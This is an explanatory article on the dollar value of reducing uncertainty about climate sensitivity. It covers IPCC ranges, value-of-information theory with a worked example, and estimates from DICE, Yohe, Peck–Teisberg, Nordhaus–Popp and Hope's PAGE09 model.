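# The dollar value of resolving uncertainty about climate sensitivity

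## What climate sensitivity is and how knowledge of it gets a price

Climate sensitivity is the amount the Earth warms when the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere doubles. Before industrialization, the atmosphere held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so the doubling will be complete at about 560. The standard best estimate of the resulting warming is 3°C, and climate scientists think it is very likely between 2°C and 5°C. A government that knew the answer was 2°C would have reason to cut emissions more slowly than one that knew it was 5°C. Because governments have to choose without knowing, they will sometimes spend too much or too little.

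Since the 1990s, economists have tried to estimate the dollar value of avoiding that mistake by learning the answer, or by learning it sooner. Their estimates run from one or two billion dollars for each year of earlier knowledge to many trillions in total. Every estimate requires a range for the warming, a model that converts warming into money, and an account of what people would do differently if they knew the answer.

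### Two measures of warming

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the long-term rise in global surface air temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the planet again sends as much energy out to space as it takes in. This definition comes from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) and leaves out the slow feedbacks from melting ice sheets. The text is the sensitivity chapter in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

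Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, compounding, which takes about 70 years. The surface responds to extra carbon dioxide within years, but the deep ocean takes centuries. In year 70 the deep ocean is still absorbing heat and holding the surface temperature down, so TCR is always lower than ECS. TCR is therefore more useful for planning sea walls for 2080, while ECS determines the eventual warming.

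The arithmetic behind ECS fits on one line:

ECS = F / λ

F is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. Using the physics of the individual processes, Forster and colleagues estimate F at 3.93 and λ at 1.16, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) explains that the warming would be only a little over 1°C without feedbacks, which add the rest. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and a planet with less snow and ice reflects less sunlight. Clouds also change, in ways that are much harder to work out, and they account for most of the uncertainty about λ.

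Because λ is in the denominator, errors of the same size in the feedbacks can change ECS by different amounts. Raising λ from 1.16 by one standard deviation, 0.40, lowers ECS by 0.9°C to 2.5°C, while reducing λ by the same amount raises ECS by 1.8°C to 5.2°C. This asymmetry explains the long tail toward high values in nearly every published distribution of ECS.

### A range that stayed put for forty years

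In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put ECS between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, based on physical intuition and two early climate models. The IPCC gave the same range in all its assessments through 2013 except the one in 2007. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018) points out that the IPCC raised the lower bound to 2°C that year and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013.

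Reading this as four decades without progress is a little unfair. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather that the Charney panel's range was "way, way too small" for what people knew in 1979. If he is right, later researchers learned a great deal about sensitivity, but they also learned how much the early estimates had missed, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the published range.

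A century and a half of thermometer readings has also failed to settle climate sensitivity for physical reasons. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool the planet and so hide an uncertain amount of the warming from carbon dioxide. In addition, warming so far has been relatively strong in places such as the western tropical Pacific, where the planet sheds extra heat easily. As it spreads to the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, λ should fall and sensitivity should rise. The temperature record therefore firmly rules out very low values of ECS but hardly limits how high it could be.

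The 2021 assessment broke the pattern when Forster and colleagues combined four lines of evidence: the physics of feedbacks, the instrumental record, ancient climates, and "emergent constraints", which are relations across climate models between sensitivity and something observable. If one line of evidence cannot exclude a value but another makes it improbable, the value is improbable overall, so the combined range is narrower than most of the individual ranges. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

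| Measure | Best estimate | Likely range | Very likely range | Likely range in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C | 1.5–4.5°C |
| TCR | 1.8°C | 1.4–2.2°C | 1.2–2.4°C | 1.0–2.5°C |

ECS is almost certainly above 1.5°C, but the chapter reports only medium confidence in the upper bound of 5°C, and a higher value remains possible.

Work since then has mostly cast doubt on the low end of the range. Satellite measurements show that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it emits, has grown since 2001. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this growth. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, report that natural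 variability has also slightly cooled recent decades. They conclude that earlier estimates of TCR from temperature trends were too low, but add that constraints from short, recent trends are much less certain. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (2026) finds that models with moderate sensitivity best match the size of the imbalance, rather than its trend. These studies don't settle where sensitivity lies between 2.5°C and 4°C.

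### Why the high end weighs so much

Each additional degree of warming does more damage than the one before, so a range of possible temperatures is worse on average than its midpoint. Wagner and Zeckhauser, for example, call even odds of 2°C or 4°C "far worse" than 3°C for sure.

How much worse the gamble is depends on the damage curve. If damage grows with the square of warming, the gamble causes an average of (4 + 16)/2 = 10 units of damage, only 11% more than the 9 units from a certain 3°C. If damage grows with the fourth power, the gamble causes 136 units compared with 81, or 68% more. The case for worrying about the high end therefore depends partly on damage growing faster than the square of warming, and few studies have measured damage at those temperatures.

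The lopsided distribution makes things worse, because in the illustrative curve that Wagner and Zeckhauser fit to the 2013 range, 11% of the probability lies above 4.5°C, where each further degree costs the most. But they concede that the higher the equilibrium sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach equilibrium, so the worst damage arrives late, and economists give late damage less weight. Consistent with this, Forster and colleagues note that the chance of a high TCR changes little when the chance of a high ECS goes up, so warming in a world with an ECS of 5°C may look rather ordinary for several decades.

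### From emissions to dollars

Economists put a dollar value on knowledge of climate sensitivity using integrated assessment models, computer models that join a simple climate to a simple world economy. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. It has 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code, and a 1,000-year run takes five seconds (Nordhaus 2017, *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*). This speed helps because valuing knowledge means solving the model many times under different assumptions about the climate.

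The calculation in such a model follows a chain:

1. Economic activity produces emissions. Policy removes some share of them, and economists call this removal abatement.
2. Emissions raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, less what oceans and plants absorb.
3. The extra carbon dioxide warms the planet, with a delay because of the ocean. ECS enters at this step, usually as a single number that the modeller sets.
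4. Warming destroys part of the world's output, by an amount that the damage function fixes.
5. Abatement uses up output too. The cheapest cuts come first, so the cost rises faster than the share of emissions removed.
6. People consume or invest what remains. The model adds up the welfare from consumption over all future years, giving later years less weight.

An optimising model such as DICE then searches for the path of abatement and investment that maximises the total in step 6. In other models, the user chooses a policy and the model calculates the result.

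The usual damage function is quadratic. If Y is output without climate change and T is warming in degrees, output after damage is

Y / (1 + b₁T + b₂T²)

For small losses, the share of output lost at warming T is about b₁T + b₂T². Modellers often set b₁ to zero, so doubling the warming roughly quadruples the damage. Wagner and Zeckhauser compare this with an exponential version in which the surviving share is exp(−βT²). With β chosen to match, the two curves agree at 4°C, and the exponential one gives larger losses beyond that. We can't tell from the data which is right, because damage studies generally stop at about 3°C of warming, as Nordhaus acknowledges. He also reviewed 25 years of revisions to his own model and found large changes on the economic side and much smaller ones in the climate equations.

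The weight on later years comes from the discount rate r, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses lose value when people compare them with present ones. A stream of losses X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, one for each coming year, has the present value

PV = X₁/(1 + r) + X₂/(1 + r)² + X₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Damage of $1 trillion a century from now has a present value of about $7.6 billion when discounted at 5% a year and about $85 billion at 2.5%. The discount rate similarly affects everything these models produce, including a standard output called the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Nordhaus estimates $22 at a 5% discount rate and $133 at 2.5%.

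### What it means for information to have a value

Uncertainty about warming is expensive, as the gamble between 2°C and 4°C illustrates, but research would not save that expense. Learning the true sensitivity does not convert the gamble into a certain 3°C. It reveals whether the number is 2 or 4, and all of the gain comes from choosing better afterwards. This leads to the standard definition:

value of information = expected loss when deciding now − expected loss when deciding after the news

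Write a for the action, X for the unknown quantity and L(a, X) for the resulting loss, counting both damage and the cost of abatement. E stands for the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. Then

V = min over a of E[L(a, X)] − E[min over a of E[L(a, X) | news]]

In the first term, a decision-maker picks a single action and keeps it whatever X turns out to be. In the second, they hear the news and then pick the best action given what they heard, and the term averages the results over all the news that might have come. V cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the news. It is zero when no possible news would change their choice.

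That last case can arise in an ordinary engineering decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) works through a choice among three protection systems, which could be levees. The systems cost €13, €15 and €17 million. Adding expected damage brings the totals to €18.31, €15.84 and €17.12 million, so the middle system is the best choice. The strength of each system is equally uncertain. Knowing the exact strength of the cheapest would be worth €459,000, because it might prove strong enough to build. Knowing the exact strength of the most expensive is worth nothing, because even if it could never fail, it would still cost €17 million, more than the expected total for the middle one.

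Published estimates value different kinds of knowledge. Perfect information means knowing an uncertain quantity exactly. Straub and colleagues reserve the term for exact knowledge of every uncertain input at once, and call exact knowledge of a single input "partial perfect information". An example is knowing ECS exactly while the other inputs, such as damages and economic growth, remain uncertain. Climate economists mostly call this "perfect information about climate sensitivity". The values of knowing each input do not simply add up, because knowing two inputs together may be worth more or less than the sum of knowing each alone.

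Real research provides partial information, which narrows the range of possible values without reducing it to a single value. Partial information can be worth nearly as much as perfect information but never more, so the estimated value of perfect information is an upper limit on what a research programme could be worth.

The value of earlier information is the gain from learning climate sensitivity sooner instead of later. This comparison is often more realistic than one with never learning it, because temperature measurements will continue whatever anyone funds. It also gives smaller values, because learning later still does some good.

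Modellers make these comparisons using two kinds of run. In "learn then act", the sensitivity is known from the start, and each possible climate gets its own best policy from the first year. In "act then learn", the same policy applies to every possible climate until some date, say 2040, when the sensitivity becomes known and the policies can differ. The difference in expected welfare between the two runs is the value of knowing the sensitivity now rather than in 2040. If the sensitivity never becomes known in the second run, the difference is the full value of perfect information.

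### A worked example

A small case shows where the money comes from. Let a be the share of the world's emissions that policy removes, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Let D be the present value of climate damage if nobody cuts at all, in trillions of dollars. Removing all emissions costs 40 trillion, and removing a smaller share costs 40a², so that the first cuts are cheap and the last ones dear. The total loss is

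L = D(1 − a) + 40a²

Climate sensitivity is either low, with D = 10, or high, with D = 50, and the two are equally likely. The numbers are invented, but a quadratic damage function gives about the same five-to-one ratio between damages at 4.5°C and 2°C of warming.

The best cut, a, equates the marginal cost of abatement, 80a, with the marginal saving, D, so a = D/80. If the sensitivity is unknown, the best cut depends only on the average D of 30, and is 30/80 = 0.375. Knowing the sensitivity changes the best cut to 0.125 in the low case and 0.625 in the high case.

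| | Low sensitivity (D = 10) | High sensitivity (D = 50) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut, knowing D | 0.125 | 0.625 | |
| Loss with that cut | 9.375 | 34.375 | 21.875 |
| Loss with a cut of 0.375 | 11.875 | 36.875 | 24.375 |
| Gain from knowing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Perfect information is worth $2.5 trillion. It lets policymakers avoid spending on unnecessary emissions cuts if sensitivity is low, and prevent damage that too weak a policy would have allowed if sensitivity is high. High sensitivity still costs the world more than $34 trillion with perfect information. The $2.5 trillion is only the gain from making a better decision, about a tenth of the expected loss.

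The result generalises. Replace 40 by any cost k. The best cut is then D/(2k), and putting it back into the loss gives D − D²/(4k). A decision-maker who knows only the average of D, written μ, can expect a loss of μ − μ²/(4k). One who will learn D first can expect μ − E[D²]/(4k). Subtract the second from the first, and what remains is

value of perfect information = (E[D²] − μ²)/(4k) = Var(D)/(4k)

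The variance Var(D) is the average squared distance of D from its mean. Here both values lie 20 away from 30, so the variance is 400, which gives a value of 400/(4 × 40) = 2.5. This value depends on the spread of damage, not its average level. Doubling every damage figure would quadruple the variance and therefore the value. Straub and colleagues derive a similar result for engineering. When the penalty for a wrong design grows with the square of the error, perfect information is worth a constant times the variance of the unknown demand.

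The formula holds only while the best cut lies between 0 and 1, which here means D between 0 and 80. If D were either 100 or 180, the best policy would be to cut everything in both cases, so learning which value is right would be worth nothing. With a spread twice as wide as before, the formula would wrongly give $10 trillion.

### Knowing a little more, and knowing sooner

The same formula gives the value of partial information, which is the variance it removes divided by 4k. Halving the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, removes three quarters of the variance, so it is worth three quarters as much as resolving the uncertainty completely. In the example, that is $1.875 trillion out of $2.5 trillion.

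We can check this with an imaginary test that reports "low" or "high" and is right 93.3% of the time. After a report of "high", the expected D is 47.3 and the best cut is 0.59. After "low", they are 12.7 and 0.16. The remaining standard deviation is 10, half the original 20, and the expected saving is $1.875 trillion. A test that is right only 75% of the time saves $0.625 trillion, a quarter of the maximum. Returns diminish because the first halving of the standard deviation provides 75% of the maximum saving and the second only about 19%, so the IPCC's narrowing of the range in 2021 may already have captured a good part of the value.

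Timing can be added to the example just as crudely. Suppose the gain from perfect knowledge is $2.5 trillion whenever the knowledge arrives, and waiting only postpones it. At a discount rate of 5%, the same gain 20 years from now has a present value of $0.94 trillion, so learning today instead of in 20 years is worth about $1.56 trillion. Learning today instead of next year is worth about $119 billion. The same example can therefore give a value of $2.5 trillion or one about twenty times smaller, depending on what learning today is compared with. The example leaves out that emissions continue during the wait and can't be cut retroactively.

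*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) estimates how quickly knowledge of climate sensitivity will improve without any special effort. It generates artificial records of future surface temperature and ocean heat from a simple climate model with a chosen sensitivity, then tests how well that sensitivity can be inferred from the records alone. With a true ECS of 3°C, the observations from 2020 to 2050 shrink the 5–95% range for TCR by 65% and the range for ECS by 42%. If damages were proportional to sensitivity and the standard deviation shrank with the range, then under the variance formula those thirty years of observations would provide about 88% of the value of knowing TCR and about 66% of the value of knowing ECS. The value of learning ECS earlier has to be measured against what these observations would reveal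 anyway.

Bauer and colleagues found that observations reveal TCR at much the same pace whatever its true value, but reveal ECS more slowly when it is high, which is when knowing it would matter most. Most of this century's warming comes from the fast response of the surface, which reveals little about the slow response of the deep ocean. If the true ECS is low, observations up to 2100 narrow the 5–95% range to a width of 1.16°C. If it is about 5°C, the range in 2100 is still 2.9°C wide, and the central estimate is off by 16%.

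## The first estimates, from models that choose the best emissions path

In the 1990s several economists used integrated assessment models to estimate the value of learning about the climate sooner. They mostly assumed a date, often 2020, on which everyone would learn the truth, rather than modeling how quickly observations would reveal climate sensitivity. They then calculated how much better off the world would be if everyone learned it earlier.

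### One path before the news, several after it

The studies compare "learn then act" with "act then learn". The modeller assigns probabilities to a few possible states of the world, such as ordinary and high climate sensitivity. In the "act then learn" run, policy follows a single compromise, or "hedging", path until the chosen date, then switches to the best path for the state that turns out to be true.

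Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, credits Alan Manne and Richard Richels with introducing this kind of sequential decision to climate models in 1992. They treated the emissions target, not the climate, as uncertain. In GLOBAL 2100, their model of energy and the economy, the world had a 60% chance of needing no limit on carbon dioxide, and 24% and 16% chances of needing two different cuts from the 1990 level. Manne and Richels computed the best emissions path to follow until the target became clear.

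Ha-Duong fairly objects that the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. A path that prepares for a possible target will be stricter than one that ignores it, but part of the difference exists only because the average target is stricter than no target. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require comparing the compromise path with the best path for the average target. In the worked example that effect is zero, because the best cut under uncertainty depends only on the average damage.

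Gary Yohe, an economist at Wesleyan University, had meanwhile set out a general method for valuing climate information. *Uncertainty, Climate Change and the Economic Value of Information* (Yohe, 1991) applied it to protecting Long Beach Island in New Jersey from rising seas.

### A calculation with its numbers showing

Yohe later published a version of the global calculation in enough detail to follow step by step, in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (1996). He was taking part in a project of the Energy Modeling Forum, which has teams study the same question with different models. His model combined a detailed treatment of energy demand with the damage equations of DICE.

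In the ordinary state, ECS is 2.5°C and 3°C of warming reduces world output by 1.6%. In the bad states, ECS is 4.8°C, the loss is 12.48%, or both. These values came from surveys of experts, and each high value has a 5% chance. The true state becomes known in either 1995 or 2020.

Yohe's model sets the carbon tax equal to the expected damage from one more tonne of carbon, so a higher tax means a stricter policy. If everyone knew the ordinary state was true, the best tax in 2020 would be $8.07 per tonne of carbon, or about $2.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The table gives his results for the middle of seven emissions scenarios, in 1990 dollars. Each row pairs one bad case with the ordinary state.

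| Bad case | Chance | Best 2020 tax if everyone knew it was true | Compromise tax in 2020 | Value of learning in 1995 instead of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity only | 5% | $15.67 | $9.02 | $0.7 billion |
| High damages only | 5% | $60.15 | $18.49 | $19.7 billion |
| Both, if independent | 0.25% | $120.73 | $13.71 | $5.29 billion |
| Both, if they always go together | 5% | $120.73 | $24.98 | $91.3 billion |

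Learning 25 years sooner whether climate sensitivity is high is worth $0.7 billion, or about $28 million for each year sooner. The value doesn't exceed about $2 billion in any of the seven scenarios.

The variance formula from the worked example explains most of this pattern. With two states, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between them, where p is the chance of the bad one. The best tax moves in proportion to damage, so the gap between the best taxes can be used in the formula. That gap is $52 when only damages are high and $113 when both are high, 2.2 times as wide. With the same 5% chance, the formula gives a value 4.7 times as large when both are high, compared with 4.6 times in Yohe's model. When only sensitivity is high, the gap is just $7.60, and the formula gives about $0.4 billion, somewhat less than the model's $0.7 billion.

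Nearly doubling ECS changes the best tax so little partly because the ocean delays much of the extra warming. Without any controls, the world in Yohe's model warms by 2.3°C between 1990 and 2100 in the ordinary state and by 3.5°C with high sensitivity. Under his ordinary damage function, those temperatures cost about 0.9% and 2.2% of world output in 2100. He also discounts these losses heavily, at 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person.

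### Worth a lot, but in no hurry

Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg had applied the same design a few years earlier, using a model called CETA (Carbon Emissions Trajectory Assessment) and a simple decision tree. *Global warming uncertainties and the value of information* (1993) found that eventually resolving the uncertainty would be worth a great deal compared with the research budgets of the day, and that knowing the cost of warming mattered nearly as much as knowing its extent. But a conference version, *Summary of global warming uncertainties and the value of information* (1994), found that resolving the uncertainty immediately would not be worth much more than resolving it within about twenty years, and concluded that there is time to plan research carefully.

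Learning climate sensitivity can be worth a lot even if there is no hurry to learn it, because the value is measured against never learning. The worked example, in which a twenty-year wait at a 5% discount rate reduced the gain by 62%, exaggerates the loss from waiting because it postpones the entire gain. In a model that sets a path of policy over time, learning in twenty years makes policy worse only during those twenty years, and the best policies for different sensitivities differ little that early.

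In Yohe's estimates, the best tax for high sensitivity exceeds the best tax for the ordinary state by $1.43 in 2000 and by $22.37 in 2050. If the cost of a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, setting the tax for the wrong state costs about 245 times as much in 2050 as in 2000, or about 21 times as much after discounting at 5%. Most of the cost of not knowing the true state therefore falls late enough that learning it in 2020 would come in time to prevent it.

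According to the IPCC's 2001 assessment, Peck and Teisberg also found in their 1993 paper that the best policy responds more to uncertainty about the power in the damage function than to uncertainty about its scale. Doubling the scale doubles the damage at every temperature. Once the warming has fully arrived, damage at an ECS of 4.8°C is 3.7 times the damage at 2.5°C if the power is 2, and 7.1 times if it is 3. The value of an accurate figure for ECS therefore can't be known without knowing the power.

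Peck and Teisberg then replaced smooth damages with the risk of large losses, in a version of the model called CETA-R. Their 1996 paper, *Uncertainty and the Value of Information with Stochastic Losses from Global Warming*, gave each of three key parameters a high or a low value, which makes eight possible states. The best policy under uncertainty resembled the best policy when all three were low. They also found that the value of learning immediately rises sharply with the length of the wait it avoids. The "no hurry" conclusion therefore applied to a twenty-year wait and does not carry over to a fifty-year one.

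All the values so far assume that governments already follow the best compromise path. According to the conference version, early resolution may be worth up to three orders of magnitude more if politics would otherwise produce a bad policy and early news would prevent it. Most of that gain would come from dropping the bad policy, which governments could in principle do without any news. The gain therefore counts as a benefit of research only if the news is what changes their minds.

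### One to two billion dollars a year

The best-known figure comes from William Nordhaus and David Popp, who used PRICE, a probabilistic extension of Nordhaus's earlier climate-economy models. *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (Nordhaus and Popp, 1997) estimated that each year sooner that uncertainty is resolved is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. Their 1996 working paper had put the lower end at $1.5 billion. They used five approaches to value information about all the uncertain parameters together and about individual ones. A 2022 update of PRICE belongs with the estimates that hold policy to a temperature limit.

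The figure is the value of resolving uncertainty about all the inputs, including climate sensitivity. Damages and the cost of cutting emissions were the most important unknowns, and resolving those two would contribute 75% of the value. That leaves about $250 million to $500 million a year for climate sensitivity and all the other inputs combined. This is only a rough ceiling for climate sensitivity, because the values of resolving separate uncertainties do not simply add up.

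Yohe's results are similar in size when spread over his 25 years. Learning about damages alone is worth about $0.8 billion a year, and learning about both damages and sensitivity is worth about $3.7 billion a year if the two always go together.

The studies disagree, though, about the relative importance of the climate and the economy. Peck and Teisberg rank the extent of warming slightly ahead of its cost. In Yohe's median scenario, knowing damages is worth 28 times as much as knowing sensitivity, and Nordhaus and Popp also put damages near the top. These rankings depend heavily on how wide a range the modeller gives each unknown. Yohe's high damages are 7.8 times the ordinary ones, while his high sensitivity is 1.9 times the ordinary value. Both ratios come from surveys of experts, who may have been more willing to name extreme numbers for damages, which few people had measured.

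By Nordhaus and Popp's figures, a research programme that brought complete answers forward by five years would be worth $5 billion to $10 billion. That could pay for a lot of science, but it is far less than the later trillion-dollar estimates. The yearly figure is small for three reasons, some better supported than others: the compromise path is close to right in the early decades, later policy can correct mistakes, and damages in the models are low.

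### How close the compromise path comes

There is good evidence that the models produce this result. Ha-Duong quotes Peck and Teisberg's finding that the best emissions over the next 20 or 40 years are "roughly the same regardless of how uncertainties are resolved". Seven modelling teams in the Energy Modeling Forum project found little reason to hedge. According to the technical summary of the IPCC assessment, near-term paths in such models diverge "only modestly". In Yohe's median scenario, the possibility of high sensitivity raises the 2020 tax by 95 cents.

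But the IPCC chapter attributes the small amount of hedging in the seven models to the 0.25% chance of the bad case, a figure that assumes high sensitivity and high damages are independent. Raising that chance to 5% makes Yohe's value 17 times as large. However, 5% is the extreme assumption, and Yohe thought it hard to explain why the two would be correlated.

For sensitivity alone, a 5% chance of 4.8°C still looks reasonable beside the IPCC's 2021 range, but Yohe put the other 95% at exactly 2.5°C. His two-point distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5°C, while the experts in the survey behind it typically gave 1.4°C. Under the variance formula, restoring their spread makes information about ECS nearly eight times as valuable, raising the estimate from $0.7 billion to about $5.5 billion. This correction is crude, since damage doesn't rise in a straight line with ECS, but it suggests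 that the design left out most of the uncertainty it was meant to value. Even so, the corrected value is only about $220 million for each year of earlier knowledge.

In Peck and Teisberg's version with large losses, if the best compromise resembles the policy for the mildest of eight states, it is close to right only when the truth is fairly mild. It can be wrong for the bad states and still be the best choice in the models because those states are improbable, or because there is still time to change the policy.

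The approach can also fail when governments refuse to exceed a fixed limit. In a later paper, *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe found that a tight limit on the speed and amount of warming seems to justify unusually severe early cuts, so a mild start is no longer approximately correct.

### Whether later policy can repair the mistake

In Yohe's model, if the world learns in 2020 that the 0.25% case is true, the tax jumps from $13.71 that year to $210.49 in 2030, compared with $163 if everyone had known since 1995. Carbon emissions fall by a third in those ten years, from 9.0 to 6.0 billion tonnes.

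This happens smoothly because firms in the model choose each year's fuel based on that year's prices. Real power stations last for decades, and their owners would lose money by closing them early. The IPCC chapter notes that any path could be corrected at no cost if there were no inertia, but that in the real world "changing course may be very costly". A model that leaves out this cost undervalues early news about the bad state.

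However, inertia makes it hard to correct for cutting emissions too much as well as too little. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, so a government that cuts too little can't take its past emissions back. If sensitivity proves to be low, it also can't recover money spent on closing usable power stations. Ha-Duong calls these environmental and investment irreversibility, and says the studies of the 1990s disagreed about which was stronger. Nordhaus found in 1994 that introducing uncertainty into DICE raised the best rate of emissions control by about 50%. Charles Kolstad used a stochastic version of the same model that year and found that investment irreversibility had the stronger effect.

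Ha-Duong tried to settle the question with a much simpler choice. The world either starts cutting emissions at once or stays close to business as usual until 2020. It then learns whether climate damages are high or low, and chooses whether to stabilise carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. He solved the problem twice, once with the world learning the damages before it chooses the level and once with the world having to choose without knowing them.

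News in 2020 is worth more if the world has cut emissions early, because reaching 450 ppm is then cheaper. Ha-Duong's option value is the value of that news after early cuts minus its value after waiting. He found it to be about half of the opportunity cost of early cuts, which is the extra expected cost they appear to have when one ignores learning. For example, if cutting early looked $100 billion more expensive than waiting, counting the ability to respond to news would remove about $50 billion of that difference. In most of his cases, the environmental irreversibility was the stronger one.

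His result makes it harder to explain the low yearly figure by later correction, because correcting later is cheap only if the earlier emissions path has kept the cost down. Pindyck (2020) reaches a related conclusion, arguing that uncertainty, particularly about a catastrophic outcome, gives earlier and stronger cuts an insurance value.

The assumed date was also too early. Yohe, the Energy Modeling Forum teams and Ha-Duong all had the uncertainty end in 2020, but in 2021 the IPCC's very likely range for ECS still ran from 2°C to 5°C. The wait is therefore longer than the 25 years assumed in the 1990s studies, and in Peck and Teisberg's later model, a longer wait makes learning immediately much more valuable.

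### How much depends on low damages

Low damages are the most important of the three reasons the figure is small, because under the variance formula the value of knowing ECS grows with the square of the damages.

Yohe did not run a case in which damages were known to be high and only sensitivity was in doubt, but his taxes allow a rough estimate. If everyone knew that 3°C of warming cost 12.48% of output, the best 2020 tax would be $60.15 with ordinary sensitivity and $120.73 with high sensitivity. That gap is eight times as wide as the gap with ordinary damages, so the value of learning about sensitivity in 1995 would be about 64 times as large, or roughly $44 billion instead of $0.7 billion. Also using the experts' spread for ECS would raise it to about $350 billion, or $14 billion for each of the 25 years.

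Few experts in the 1990s would have accepted 12.48% as a central estimate, since the median answer in the survey was 1.75%. But the mean of the top 5% of the distribution was 13.6%, and the experts had no observations of a 3°C warming from which to measure its cost.

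## Hope's ten-trillion-dollar estimate from the PAGE model

In 2015, Chris Hope of Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that roughly halving the uncertainty about the transient climate response (TCR) would be worth about $10 trillion. He used PAGE09 (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), a model he built. Yohe treated very costly warming as a separate case with a 5% chance, but in PAGE09 a loss of that size can occur in any run. Hope's estimate is thousands of times the one or two billion dollars that Nordhaus and Popp put on each year of earlier knowledge, but the two figures measure different things, and most of the difference disappears once both are expressed per year.

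### How PAGE09 adds up the cost of warming

PAGE2002, the previous version of the model, supplied damage estimates for the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. PAGE09, described in Hope's *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model* (2011), divides the world into eight regions and the years to 2200 into ten periods. Each run starts with a random draw for every uncertain input. *Results from the PAGE09 model*, a set of slides by Hope from 2012, gives totals of 112 uncertain inputs and 100,000 runs.

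Most inputs have a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The draws use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from every slice, so that rare values turn up about as often as they should. These are some of the inputs that matter most:

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
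| TCR | 1°C | 1.3°C | 2.8°C |
| Response time of warming | 10 years | 30 years | 65 years |
| Economic loss at about 3°C, share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Non-economic loss at about 3°C, share of GDP | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Warming at which a discontinuity becomes possible | 2°C | 3°C | 4°C |
| Chance of a discontinuity per further degree | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss if it occurs, share of GDP | 5% | 15% | 25% |
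| Discount rate before allowing for growth | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

A discontinuity is a large, one-time change such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. On average it costs 15% of GDP, roughly fifteen times the ordinary economic and non-economic losses from 3°C of warming. The loss builds up over decades. The model calculates damage from rising seas separately.

The losses in the table apply to the European Union, and Hope scales them for the other seven regions. The model also gives each dollar more weight where people are poorer. At its average settings, a small loss in Africa and the Middle East in 2008 counts for about ten times as much as the same loss in the European Union. By default, the model weights abatement costs the same way. A trillion dollars in PAGE09 therefore measures welfare in European terms, rather than an amount in a national budget.

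For each run, the model adds the present values of climate damage, abatement costs and adaptation costs, such as spending on sea walls. Hope calls this sum the total effect. *How deep should the deep cuts be?* (Hope 2009) used PAGE2002 and defined the best emissions path as the single path with the lowest mean total effect across all runs.

Draws with bad outcomes have a large effect on the mean. *New Insights from the PAGE09 Model* (Hope 2011) estimates a mean social cost of carbon of $106 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a range from $12 to $290. The highest values come from draws in which the extra tonne makes a discontinuity happen sooner.

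### Halving the range

Hope's *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015) turns the search for the best path into a price for information. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the existing range for TCR, 1°C to 2.8°C, and find the emissions path with the lowest mean total effect.
2. Suppose that research about halves the range, so that its width falls from 1.8°C to about 0.9°C.
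3. Re-optimise emissions for the narrower range, starting either in 2020 or in 2030.
4. Take the resulting fall in the mean total effect, as a present value.

*The value of climate change research* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015) estimates that resolving uncertainty about climate sensitivity is worth about $10.3 trillion if the information comes in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it comes in time for 2030. Both figures are in 2005 dollars.

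In a simple case of such a halving, researchers learn only whether TCR lies in the lower half of the range, below 1.9°C, or in the upper half. Under Hope's triangular distribution, TCR has a 30% chance of being in the upper half. The average TCR is 1.7°C before they learn this, and either about 1.5°C or about 2.2°C afterwards. Learning which half TCR is in removes about 69% of its variance, so under the variance formula from the worked example it would provide about 69% of the value of knowing TCR exactly.

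Hope estimated the value of halving the range of uncertainty rather than eliminating it, which was unusual. Cooke and colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, note that earlier studies generally assumed people would learn a physical quantity with certainty at some future date. Hope's assumption is closer to what a research programme might achieve.

The middle 90% of Hope's starting distribution, 1.16°C to 2.43°C, is also nearly the same as the IPCC's very likely range in 2021, 1.2°C to 2.4°C. Climate scientists had therefore not halved the uncertainty by 2020, so the $10.3 trillion Hope estimated for meeting that date can no longer be gained. His $9.7 trillion estimate is for halving it by 2030.

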